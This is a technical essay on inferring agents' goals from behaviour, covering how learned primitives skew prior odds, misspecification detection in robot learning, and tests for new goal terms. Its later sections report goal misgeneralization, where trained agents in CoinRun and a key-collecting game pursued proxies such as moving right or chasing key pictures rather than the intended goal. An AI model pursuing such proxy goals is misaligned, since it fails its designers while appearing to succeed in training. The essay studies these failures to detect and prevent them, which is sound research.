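Adding a defined primitive does not change which goals a language can express, but it changes their prior probabilities, which determine the goal an observer infers when several fit the behavior equally well. This matters most when the observer learns its primitives from goals it has inferred itself. The prior determines which goals the search finds, and those goals are added to the corpus. Compression turns the parts they share into named primitives, which make similar goals more probable in the next search. The new primitives may only shorten the descriptions of goals the language already favored, while the observer becomes more confident in those goals.

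### From a tie to near certainty

A cut-down language for the room with the marked zone is enough to follow this loop. It has eight equally likely symbols: *each*, *and*, *iff*, *red*, *ball*, *in_zone*, *at_end* and the variable *x*. The operator *each* takes two conditions and requires every object that meets the first to meet the second. *Iff* holds when its two parts are both true or both false. Compare two goals:

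- each(and(red(x), ball(x)), at_end(in_zone(x))): every red ball ends up in the zone.
- each(iff(red(x), ball(x)), at_end(in_zone(x))): every red ball and every blue cube ends up in the zone.

Both programs have nine nodes and take 27 bits, so they have equal prior probability. They also call for the same behavior in a room with red balls, red cubes and blue balls but no blue cubes.

Suppose the observer watches two agents in such rooms. The first carries the red balls into the zone. The second starts with a full zone and removes everything except the red balls. For each agent, a program with "and" and a program with "iff" fit equally well, and the observer records whichever its search tries first, say "and". The corpus now contains "red and ball" in two different programs. Naming that condition removes four nodes from each program and the definition adds five, so the total shrinks by three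 nodes and compression adds the name.

A third agent then carries red balls into the zone, again with no blue cubes in the room. The first goal now takes five nodes and its rival still takes nine, in a language of nine symbols:

$$\frac{8^{-9}}{8^{-9}} = 1 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{9^{-5}}{9^{-9}} = 9^4 = 6{,}561$$

The observer has learned nothing about whether any of these agents wants blue cubes, yet the prior probability of the first goal has risen by a factor of about 2,270. The rival's has fallen by a factor of 2.9, because each node is slightly less probable in the larger language.

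The new name also affects which goals the search tests. If any sequence of symbols counts as a program, there are about 66,000 programs of up to five nodes and 436 million of up to nine. An observer that tries short programs first and stops at the first one that fits will find the red-ball goal among the 66,000 and never test the rival.

The loop can then repeat. Once three agents in the corpus have the red-ball goal, naming the whole five-node program saves a net seven nodes. The goal now takes one node in a language of ten symbols, and the odds in its favor reach $10^8$ to 1. After that, even unrelated names increase the odds, because each new symbol makes every node less probable, and the rival has nine nodes while the favored goal has one. With twenty symbols, the odds would be about 26 billion to 1.

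### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 6,561 depends on the name standing for the whole condition. If the caller had to pass x, the favored program would take six nodes and the odds would be 729 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the rival can't use the new name and that all symbols are equally likely. If the observer instead gave frequent symbols shorter codes, each use of the name would shorten its code.

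Learned helpers can spread quickly once a search starts using them. In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (2026), a system searched for programs that generate video game levels. After the programs began calling learned helpers, adoption stayed above roughly 80% in most later generations, with about 15 to 20 calls per program. The programs still had to perform well when the system ran them.

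DreamCoder's penalty on large libraries doesn't restore the balance between the two goals. It can stop the system from adding a name that shortens programs too little, but once the name is added, both goals are written in the same language, so the penalty cancels out of the odds between them.

A more important assumption is that the observer records only one goal for each agent. Suppose it recorded both rival goals at half weight. After two agents, each condition would count as one occurrence, and naming it would remove four nodes but add five. After four agents, the observer would name both conditions at the same time, and the odds between the goals would stay even. DreamCoder similarly keeps the five most probable solutions to a task and weights them by probability. This helps only if the rival solutions are among the five, and any difference in their weights carries over into the next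 library.

### Why programs suffer less

Even a short sorting program, if it is wrong, fails when someone runs it on a list it can't sort. In DreamCoder's list-processing experiment, each task came with 15 input-output examples. Several programs can pass all 15 and still differ on other lists, so ordinary programming is somewhat underdetermined too. But the person who set the task knows what the program should do and can supply a sixteenth example.

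An observer can't look up the right answer in this way, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data often leave the question open. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from people's choices. The paper describes a model of the Danish car market that was fitted under a high tax on new cars and then used to predict the effects of lower taxes. Denmark's tax had varied little, so past data offered few direct checks on those predictions, and two accounts of drivers' preferences could agree about the old tax but disagree about a new one.

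Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more stubborn ambiguity, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Let a planner $p$ be a rule that turns a reward $R$ into a policy, and define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

An agent that wants red balls in the zone and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants them kept out and always picks the worst plan. Watching them in more rooms won't distinguish them. A preference for simplicity won't either, because negating both the goal and the planner makes the description only slightly longer. The noisy choice rule avoids this problem by assuming that better actions are more probable. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the behavior.

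### When more data correct the prior

A well-known reason to think the choice of language shouldn't matter much is that any two universal programming languages can translate each other's programs. The length of the shortest description of anything therefore differs between them by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when a learner predicts a computable sequence with a universal prior, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the length of the sequence's shortest description, so changing the language adds only a constant number of errors.

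The constant can be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could build a language in which a favorite hypothesis has the code "0" and every alternative is extremely long. For the two goals in the small room, the difference is modest, since odds of 6,561 to 1 amount to 12.7 bits. Whether data overcome it depends on the second term of

$$\log_2(\text{posterior odds}) = \log_2(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_t \log_2 \frac{P(a_t \mid g_1)}{P(a_t \mid g_2)}$$

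Each step in the corridor with the red and blue balls provided about 2.9 bits of evidence, so five equally informative steps would reverse the preference. If only one room in a hundred contains a blue cube, the correction still happens, but later. If no room contains one, every term in the sum is zero, and the odds remain 6,561 to 1 even after a million recordings.

As long as the rooms stayed the same, this observer would make no prediction errors that its rival hypothesis could have avoided. The theorem about prediction therefore allows an observer to be wrong about the goal forever. The bound also applies to a fixed pair of languages, while the loop keeps changing the language. After the loop's second turn, the same two goals were 26.6 bits apart.

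Acting on a belief can also prevent the evidence that would test it from appearing. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a prior that gives high probability to a world where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the policy, that world looks the same as an ordinary one, so experience never lowers its probability. As long as the policy's expected reward stays reasonable, AIXI never departs from it and never learns whether departing would end the rewards. A helper robot could get stuck in a milder way. If it stocked the rooms with objects it thought the agent wanted, it would bring red balls and leave the blue cubes in the cupboard.

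### The same evidence in a different order

Experiments with people show how much an early concept can affect later ones. In *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022), 165 participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots bump into a stick made of segments, which then changed length. The stick's new length was its old length times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. Participants saw six examples in two batches of three. After each batch, they wrote their best guess at the rule and predicted the results of eight new cases.

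In the simple batch, the eggs had no spots, so only the multiplication mattered. One group saw this batch first, and another saw it second. A third group saw it first, followed by a batch in which the spots varied but every egg had one stripe.

| Order of examples | Stated the true rule | Correct predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple batch, then full rule | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| Full rule, then simple batch | 0% | 33.0% |
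| Simple batch, then spots with one stripe | 29.6% | 49.1% |

Random guessing would have produced 5.9% correct predictions. The first two groups saw the same six examples, which stayed on the screen until the end, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Of the people in the first group who found the multiplication after three examples, 75.9% went on to state the full rule. In the group that started with the harder batch, 81.8% began with complicated rules. Only 41.8% of that group found the multiplication when they then saw the simple examples, compared with 51.8% of the people who saw those examples first.

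Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, extended this work to four experiments and found strong order effects throughout. For the central comparison, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* that accuracy on new cases was 45% when the simple examples came first and 22% when they came second. Almost half of the people who saw the simple examples first guessed the intended concept, while nobody in the other group did.

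Zhao, Lucas and Bramley's *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse* explains the difference with an adaptor grammar's cache. A learner that has stored "stripes times length" can subtract the spots in one further step, while one that has stored a complicated rule builds on that instead. A model with a fixed set of primitives failed to reproduce the effect because it was likely to find the true rule in either order. The plain caching model was too sensitive to order and didn't improve at all when the simple examples came second. The best fit came from a caching model that partly reprocessed the examples in the other order, which people could do by looking back at the screen.

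These experiments concern causal rules, not goals, and they are mainly evidence about reach. Several participants proposed a rule that explained only four of the six examples, so they could see evidence against it. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley call this a learning trap in *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, meaning that an unsuitable concept is hard to discard once formed. The observer in the small room is worse off because its favored goal explains every example, so nothing prompts it to reconsider.

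### Compressing past tasks or future ones

People may also use a different rule from compression algorithms when choosing what to store. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, by Hernandez Cano and colleagues, distinguishes two objectives. Retrospective compression, which DreamCoder and Stitch use, picks the helpers (stored parts) that save the most nodes in the programs written so far. Prospective compression picks the helpers with the largest expected saving over all programs, including those for future tasks, which are forecast from the tasks seen so far.

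The researchers recruited 60 people, 30 for each of two sequences of tasks, to build black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from six basic shapes and seven operations. They excluded nine for not engaging with the task, according to their appendix. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper and use it in later tasks. In the first sequence, each of 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so saving patterns that had already been useful was a good strategy. In the second, 16 patterns came in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined a hidden shared part with other shapes in four fixed ways, and none was a convenient shortcut to another in its group.

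With their helpers, people took an average of 3.9 steps per pattern in the first sequence and 4.5 in the second, while programs written in the basic shapes would have needed 8.6 and 9.6. The researchers then measured how well the most popular human helpers compressed the full set of solutions, including those to later tasks. In the first sequence, these helpers and the ones chosen by retrospective compression both came close to the best compression possible with hindsight. In the second, the human helpers again came close, and they did better than those chosen by retrospective compression or by a language model.

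The comparison somewhat favors people because it pools the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes. The retrospective algorithm had no group to average over. The study also didn't include an algorithm that forecasts future tasks, so it doesn't show how people forecast them. Still, the second sequence is a fairly clear case where the past corpus alone was a poor guide to which parts to keep.

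### Ways to weaken the loop

Training on sampled programs might help if they are more varied than the goals in the corpus. Ellis and colleagues' DreamCoder already trains its search network this way, but it samples the programs from the current library. In the small language, one draw produces the single symbol for "red and ball" one time in nine, while five draws produce the five symbols of "red iff ball" in order about one time in 59,000.

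DreamCoder also trains its network to find only the most probable solution to each task. This helps with ordinary programs, because many of the discarded solutions are the same function written another way. With goals, however, it could train the network to propose "red balls" for every ambiguous recording and never the rival goal. DreamCoder uses the sampled programs only to train the network, so they affect the search but not the prior odds.

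Adding sampled goals to the corpus would be riskier, because the observer would then learn from its own output. Psychologists study a similar process called iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next one's training data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that if the learners are Bayesian and share a prior, the chain eventually produces samples from that prior, whatever the first learner saw. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained repeatedly on their own text. Passing 50,000 passages to each new generation slowed the growth of the models' biases but didn't stop it.

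*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that making each training session slightly longer than the last can keep a language from being lost in this way, because sentences carry information about the language that produced them. Longer recordings in rooms without blue cubes would not help the observer, since they contain no information about blue cubes. It would be better to sample some training programs from the original eight-symbol grammar, which produces "and" and "iff" equally often. The network would then learn to propose both goals if its training kept every goal that fits instead of only the most probable one.

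Another remedy is to vary the corpus deliberately. If a researcher added enough goals with the "iff" condition for library learning to name that condition too, both programs would take five nodes in a language of ten symbols, and the odds would be even again. This works only for rivals the researcher has thought of. A corpus of goals that people state in words, like the bedroom games that Davidson and colleagues collected, avoids part of the problem because its entries don't depend on the observer's guesses. However, the invented games may not resemble the goals of the agents the observer later watches.

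Choosing parts for future use is attractive when tasks change predictably, as they did in the second pattern-building sequence. But an observer has to forecast future goals from those it has already inferred. If its corpus contains only red-ball goals, it will expect more of them and favor the same name that compression did.

An observer can correct the odds by keeping a copy of the original prior. Every defined primitive expands into the original symbols, so the observer can search in the new language and then score each goal by its length in the old one. Both goals then have nine nodes again, and the odds between them are even. Averaging the two priors with equal weight is much less effective. The odds are still about 1,700 to 1, because the favored goal keeps half of its very large bonus. The observer could also report the odds under both priors. A result of 1 to 1 under the old prior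 and 6,561 to 1 under the new one would show that the preference came from the library.

Scoring with the old prior doesn't help the observer find the rival, so it works best together with some search in the original language. Neither step produces evidence about blue cubes, so the observer also needs to see new behavior, perhaps by choosing where to watch the agent, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

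### The case for a learned prior

Going back to the original prior also has a drawback. The designers chose those eight symbols and made them equally likely without any particular reason to think that agents want red balls exactly as often as they want red balls and blue cubes. If agents' goals do have parts in common, watching some agents gives evidence about others, and an observer that goes back to the original prior wastes it.

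Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach an object or carry it somewhere. Their method looks for starting parameters $\theta$ of a reward network that adapt well to a new task:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

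For each training task $i$, the method adjusts $\theta$ with step size $\alpha$ to fit some demonstrations, then scores the result on other demonstrations of the same task. It therefore scores a prior by how well it helps explain new behavior, whereas compression scores a library by how much it shortens goals already in the corpus.

After training on 1,004 tasks, the method received five demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded on 77.3% of new tasks in familiar houses and 82.6% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for a network trained from scratch. Past experience didn't always help, since a network trained to do well on average across the old tasks and then adjusted to the new one reached only 60.8% in familiar houses, worse than training from scratch. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. If blue cubes were missing from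 all the demonstrations, testing on the held-out demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem.

Data from other agents can sometimes fill such a gap. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents with different rewards in the same environment, assuming the rewards are mixtures of a few shared components. No single agent then has to visit every state, as long as others visit the ones it misses. In experiments, the method recovered rewards even for states that a given agent had not visited. If some agents in the small room had come across blue cubes and ignored them, an observer could reasonably use that as evidence about an agent that had never come across one.

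How far the observer should lean toward red balls depends on what the earlier agents did. Suppose every agent has one of the two goals, and the observer starts by treating every proportion of the two as equally likely. If eight agents have each ignored a blue cube, the odds that a ninth has the red-ball goal are 9 to 1. With more possible goals or a different starting assumption, the odds could be much higher, but they would still depend on how many agents had made that choice. If the eight agents never met a blue cube, the odds for the ninth should be even. The primitive for "red and ball" gives odds of 6,561 to 1 in both cases, because they depend only on the size of the language and the number of nodes the name saves.

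## Tests for a missing goal and for a new primitive

An observer that can't express an agent's goal will still return its best available program, so it needs a way to detect when even that program fits badly. One sign, as in the maze experiments, is a low reliability parameter $\beta$, which can mean that the agent is clumsy or that its goal is missing from the list.

### Reading misfit from apparent clumsiness

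Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, turned this clue into a warning signal for robots that learn from people's physical corrections. They extended it to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot represents a possible goal as a list of weights $\theta$ on features of a trajectory, such as a cup's distance from the table. The weighted sum is a cost, and people tend to choose low-cost trajectories:

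$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \theta^\top \Phi(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ lists the feature totals for trajectory $\mathbf{x}$. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. They hold the length of $\theta$ at one, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave every probability unchanged. If the most probable $\beta$ falls below a threshold for every $\theta$, the robot can stop and ask for help, or ignore the input.

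In the room with the marked zone, suppose the right choice about each object is worth one point more than the wrong one. If the best program agrees with 19 of the agent's 20 choices, the best-fitting $\beta$ is ln 19, or about 2.9. If it agrees with 15, $\beta$ is about 1.1, and if it agrees with 10, $\beta$ is zero.

### The robot-arm experiments

In the study of demonstrations, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights on these features and nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

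When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct weights. Pooling all twelve lowered the best $\beta$ to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop, but the correct weights were still the most probable. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, so when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's probability spread over all the combinations of weights at the lowest values of $\beta$, as Bobu and colleagues had hoped.

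Corrections need a faster method, because the person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot estimates $\beta$ from wasted effort:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Someone who pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, may also lower it slightly. If the robot's only feature is height, the push looks inefficient, because pushing straight down would have lowered the arm by the same amount with less effort. In recordings from another twelve people, the estimates were significantly higher when people corrected a feature that the robot had (p = 0.0017).

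Twelve participants then corrected a robot that learned as it moved. On tasks where the relevant feature was missing, estimating $\beta$ brought the robot's trajectory significantly closer to the desired one than using a fixed $\beta$ (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$, but their ratings of whether the robot understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense because the method only discounts puzzling corrections, and the robot needs a further step to learn the missing feature.

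### When the warning fails

Bobu and colleagues also had people start from a different position and keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the resulting paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred, with high $\beta$, that people cared about the laptop. The same problem arises with the agent that collects heavy objects. "Red balls" fits every choice it makes in its training rooms, so $\beta$ is as high as it can be and gives no sign that a goal is missing.

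Bobu and colleagues describe it as a fundamental difficulty with expressive languages that a wrong hypothesis may fit the demonstrations well enough for the remaining error to look like noise. Larger and more varied sets of demonstrations make this less likely.

They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act. In their own data, people trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the best trajectory by the robot's measure dropped it to table height immediately and slid it along. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Similarly, a $\beta$ of 1.1 in the room could come from an agent that wants red balls and makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, or from one that wants heavy objects, most of which happen to be red balls.

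Library learning can make the warning less sensitive. Defined primitives add no goals to the language, so an observer that could search every program would get the same warnings with or without them. But a limited search reaches more programs with a good library, and each extra program might fit by accident.

Suppose weight is unrelated to color and shape, and the observer sees the agent make one choice about each of the four kinds of object. There are 16 possible patterns of fetching and leaving. If the search reaches only single atoms ("red") and pairs joined by "and" ("red and ball"), its eight different conditions fit eight of the patterns, and the other eight patterns lower $\beta$. Once a library lets the search reach conditions such as "anything except a red ball" and "red if and only if ball", the search can eventually fit all 16, so four choices can never trigger the warning.

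A second blue cube helps if the agent fetches one and leaves the other, because no condition on color and shape fits both choices. But a longer program might still fit, such as "fetch blue cubes only when there is a red cube in the room". A standard check is to shuffle the agent's choices and repeat the search. If the shuffled choices give nearly as high a $\beta$ as the real ones, a high $\beta$ is weak evidence that the language contains the right goal.

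### Asking people about neglected features

A person who demonstrates a task may also neglect something that they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this by giving each feature its own reliability parameter:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstrations carry almost no information about the weight $\theta_i$. The person may not care about the feature, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so the method looks for unattended features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not attend to the feature. A language model screens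 out features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Quality fell by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own attempt. Much of this difference came from how the demonstrations were weighted. After an explanation, the method can assume that people attended to the named feature and weight their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered quality, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were not statistically significant.

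A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), asks people to choose between two trajectories instead of giving extra demonstrations. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, so its most informative questions are about the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% over a standard method after five questions. In a twelve-person study, discarding the unreliable beliefs and telling people which feature to consider each improved the result significantly. In that study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In practice, a wrong diagnosis would make the robot discard good information.

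Both methods choose from a list of features that someone has supplied, so they can find a neglected feature only if it is on the list. They would not help much with the heavy-object collector either. Everything it carries in the training rooms is a red ball, so color and shape don't vary and would look well demonstrated. Even if weight were on the list, it wouldn't vary either, and the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

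### Expand the definition

Suppose a method has now proposed a new primitive for the room. Four candidates are useful for comparison:

- red_ball(x), which compression produced from earlier goals;
- heavy(x), which reads a scale under the floor;
- target(x), a neural network trained on camera images to recognize the objects that the agent carried in the training rooms;
- in_shade(x), which is true of objects in a dimly lit corner.

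The easiest test is to replace the new name with its definition and compare the resulting goals with those the observer already had. The name red_ball(x) expands into "red(x) and ball(x)", which was already the observer's top-ranked goal, so the name only re-describes it. A name for "red if and only if ball" would also expand, but it would let the observer find goals it had missed if the old search had never found any with that condition. The comparison should therefore include a record of which goals the old search found and how it ranked them. The other three candidates don't expand, because they use readings from a scale or a camera.

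This test follows from the definition of a defined primitive. Expansion is routine in program synthesis, as with DreamCoder's sorting program, but none of the goal-language studies described so far used it to decide whether a new term had added a goal. Audits of library reuse count how often programs call a term, which doesn't show whether the term added a goal.

Expanding definitions is not always enough to tell whether a goal is new. In this room, "not blue and not cube" means the same as "red and ball", so the observer has to compare the programs' scores as well as their text. For universal languages, no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same scores. Expansion also can't be applied to target(x), which has no definition, even though its network may simply have learned to recognize red balls.

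### Compare twin rooms

We can test target(x) by running it on twin situations, such as the two rooms whose blue cubes differ only in weight. If the network has learned only color and shape, it gives the same answer in both rooms, as red_ball(x) does. But heavy(x) gives different answers. The earlier twin-situations proof showed that no program over the old atoms can do that, so heavy(x) is a new atom.

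The tester has to vary the right property. These rooms have the same lighting, so comparing them would not show that in_shade(x) is also new. A tester with no particular property in mind can search the recordings for pairs that have the same label history but different values for the candidate.

If the candidate's output differs between twins, that shows only that it detects something new. A coin flip or a detector that responds to camera flicker would also pass, so the tester should record the same room several times and check that the output is stable. Even a stable difference, such as dust on one of the cubes, may not matter to the agent.

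A useful test is therefore to put the agent in both rooms. If it fetches the heavy cube on nine of its ten visits and the light cube on one of its ten visits, something outside the labels probably affects its behavior. This is much stronger evidence than a low $\beta$, since no program over the labels could have predicted the difference. Like expansion, the test follows from the definitions, and none of the goal-language studies described so far includes it.

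### Break the correlation

A new primitive should also improve predictions where the old vocabulary goes wrong. Testing this requires finding or building situations that break the correlations in the training data. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The goals "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fit the agents' behavior in training.

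When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This was evidence that the coin was not their goal, but it did not show whether they were trying to reach the wall there or just to move right. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through to the other side. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one network had learned different proxies for the coin. Ruling out each explanation took a separate intervention, and the researchers had to think of the explanation first.

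The scores from such a test need a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple script that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weaker evidence of partial success than it might seem on its own.

They then tried to recover the intended goal by running their proprietary algorithm on images from levels with moved coins, without any reward information. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

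| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

This is encouraging because the algorithm found the rival goals in images, without anyone having to write them down. But it recovered the goal the designers had intended, not the one the original agent was pursuing.

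Other researchers have studied how often training must break the correlation to prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a revealing level precisely. For a true goal and a proxy, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. The choice of $C$ matters because it sets how large a shortfall counts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without defining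 how low.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that follows the proxy can count as nearly optimal if distinguishing levels are rare enough relative to the training method's tolerance for error. In their maze experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two environments and 1% in a third. Methods that searched for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score usually needed fewer. If training contained no distinguishing levels, these methods worked only when they could create some by editing existing levels. An observer could likewise search for rooms where "red balls" and "heavy objects" predict different behavior, but only if it can build rooms with objects of different weights.

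### Charge for the new term

To score a new primitive on such rooms, subtract the cost of writing it from the improvement in prediction:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_t \log_2 \frac{P(a_t \mid g_{\text{new}})}{P(a_t \mid g_{\text{old}})} - \Delta L$$

Here $g_{\text{new}}$ is the best goal that uses the new term, $g_{\text{old}}$ is the best goal in the old language for the same rooms, and $\Delta L$ is the number of extra bits needed to write the new term and its goal.

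Weight should vary independently of color and shape in the test rooms. If every room contains a light red ball and a heavy blue cube, "blue cubes" predicts the agent's choices as well as "heavy objects" does. Suppose instead that each room has two blue cubes, one heavy and one light, and the agent has time to fetch only one. No old goal can predict which cube it takes with better than 50% accuracy. If the agent takes the heavy one nine times out of ten and the new goal predicts this rate, each room adds about 0.53 bits of evidence for the new goal on average. After about 31 rooms, that evidence outweighs the 16 bits needed to define the goal.

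A neural network with 1,000 parameters of eight bits each would need about 15,000 rooms. That penalty seems too harsh if the same network helps to explain many agents, because it can then be split among them. Testing the network on rooms it wasn't trained on also guards against overfitting.

The two parts of the gain should be reported separately, because red_ball(x) can get a positive total just by shortening goals, without predicting anything new.

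A new term can also pass by fitting the agent's mistakes. Suppose the language already has heavy(x), and the agent overlooks most objects in a dim corner. It leaves 30 of the 40 heavy objects there and fetches ten. If each goal predicts the agent's choices with 90% confidence, "heavy objects that are not in the shade" fits better than "heavy objects" by about 63 bits. It will also fit better in new rooms, because the agent makes the same mistake there. Turning on a light would help separate the two explanations. If the agent then fetches the objects, it probably hadn't seen them, although an agent that disliked shade would also fetch them.

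The same question applies to one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. It learned to collect keys for opening chests, and a corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys it had collected. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of a game trying to reach those pictures. A term for "picture of a key" would improve predictions of its behavior, but it's debatable whether the agent wanted the pictures or mistook them for keys.

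The CoinRun experiments broke correlations for trained agents, but they compared goals that researchers had described in English. They did not add a primitive to a formal goal language and penalize it for its description length. Such a penalty is a standard use of description length, but none of the goal-language studies described so far applies it to a new primitive.

### Plant a goal

The most demanding test checks the whole process against a known answer. A researcher trains an agent to collect heavy objects, leaves weight out of the goal language but keeps scale readings in the raw recordings, and runs the method meant to grow the language. The method succeeds if its final program predicts the agent's choices between new objects that differ only in weight.

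The test also needs comparison runs. With an agent that collects red balls, the method shouldn't add a term for weight. Without the scale readings, it should report a poor fit instead of a confident goal. It would also be useful to test an agent with no goal. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how well each trajectory fit a set of possible destinations with how well it fit a set of policies without goals. They estimated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for one that got lost when its starting point changed.

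Rewarding an agent for heavy objects doesn't guarantee that it will pursue weight. In CoinRun, an agent rewarded for coins learned to move right instead. The researcher should vary weight independently during training and check the agent in twin rooms before testing any method on it. A hand-written planner avoids uncertainty about the goal, but if its errors follow the noisy choice rule exactly, the test will be easier than one with a real agent.

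Researchers have run parts of this test. Bobu and colleagues planted a goal by telling people to keep the cup away from their bodies, and gave the robot no feature for it. Their method only had to detect that a feature was missing, and it failed when the paths also avoided the laptop. Choi and Kim planted rewards in their grid worlds that the supplied atoms could express, and Davidson and colleagues supplied the true goal itself in their ball-launching test. None of these studies tested whether a method could recover a planted goal that depended on something its atoms did not represent.

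Success on a planted goal could still overstate how well a method would do in practice. A researcher who plants a goal about weight knows to measure weight, whereas an observer of an unfamiliar agent may have thousands of measurements or may lack the one that matters. A fairer test would have one team plant the goals and another run the method without being told which measurements are relevant.

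## New primitives learned from raw observations

A neural network can learn a new atom such as heavy(x) from the raw state, so nobody has to write it by hand. The raw state is the positions, images and other measurements that a system records before anyone turns them into labels. But countless functions can be computed from these measurements, and the system needs a way to choose which to add. A person can teach it the right one, or it can keep whichever functions improve its planning.

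### Teaching a robot a missing feature

The coffee-carrying robot in the earlier experiments could detect from a low $\beta$ that none of its features explained a person's push, but it could only discount the push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature.

Suppose the robot has carried the cup over a laptop. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature "close to the laptop" is strong, and guides it away to a comfortable distance, where the feature is weak. The researchers call this path a feature trace. The person gives several traces that start at different heights and move in different directions. They usually don't have to assign a number to any position.

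A small neural network $\phi$ then learns to turn the raw state into a value between zero and one. It trains on pairs of states, using this formula for the probability that state $s$ shows the feature more strongly than state $s'$:

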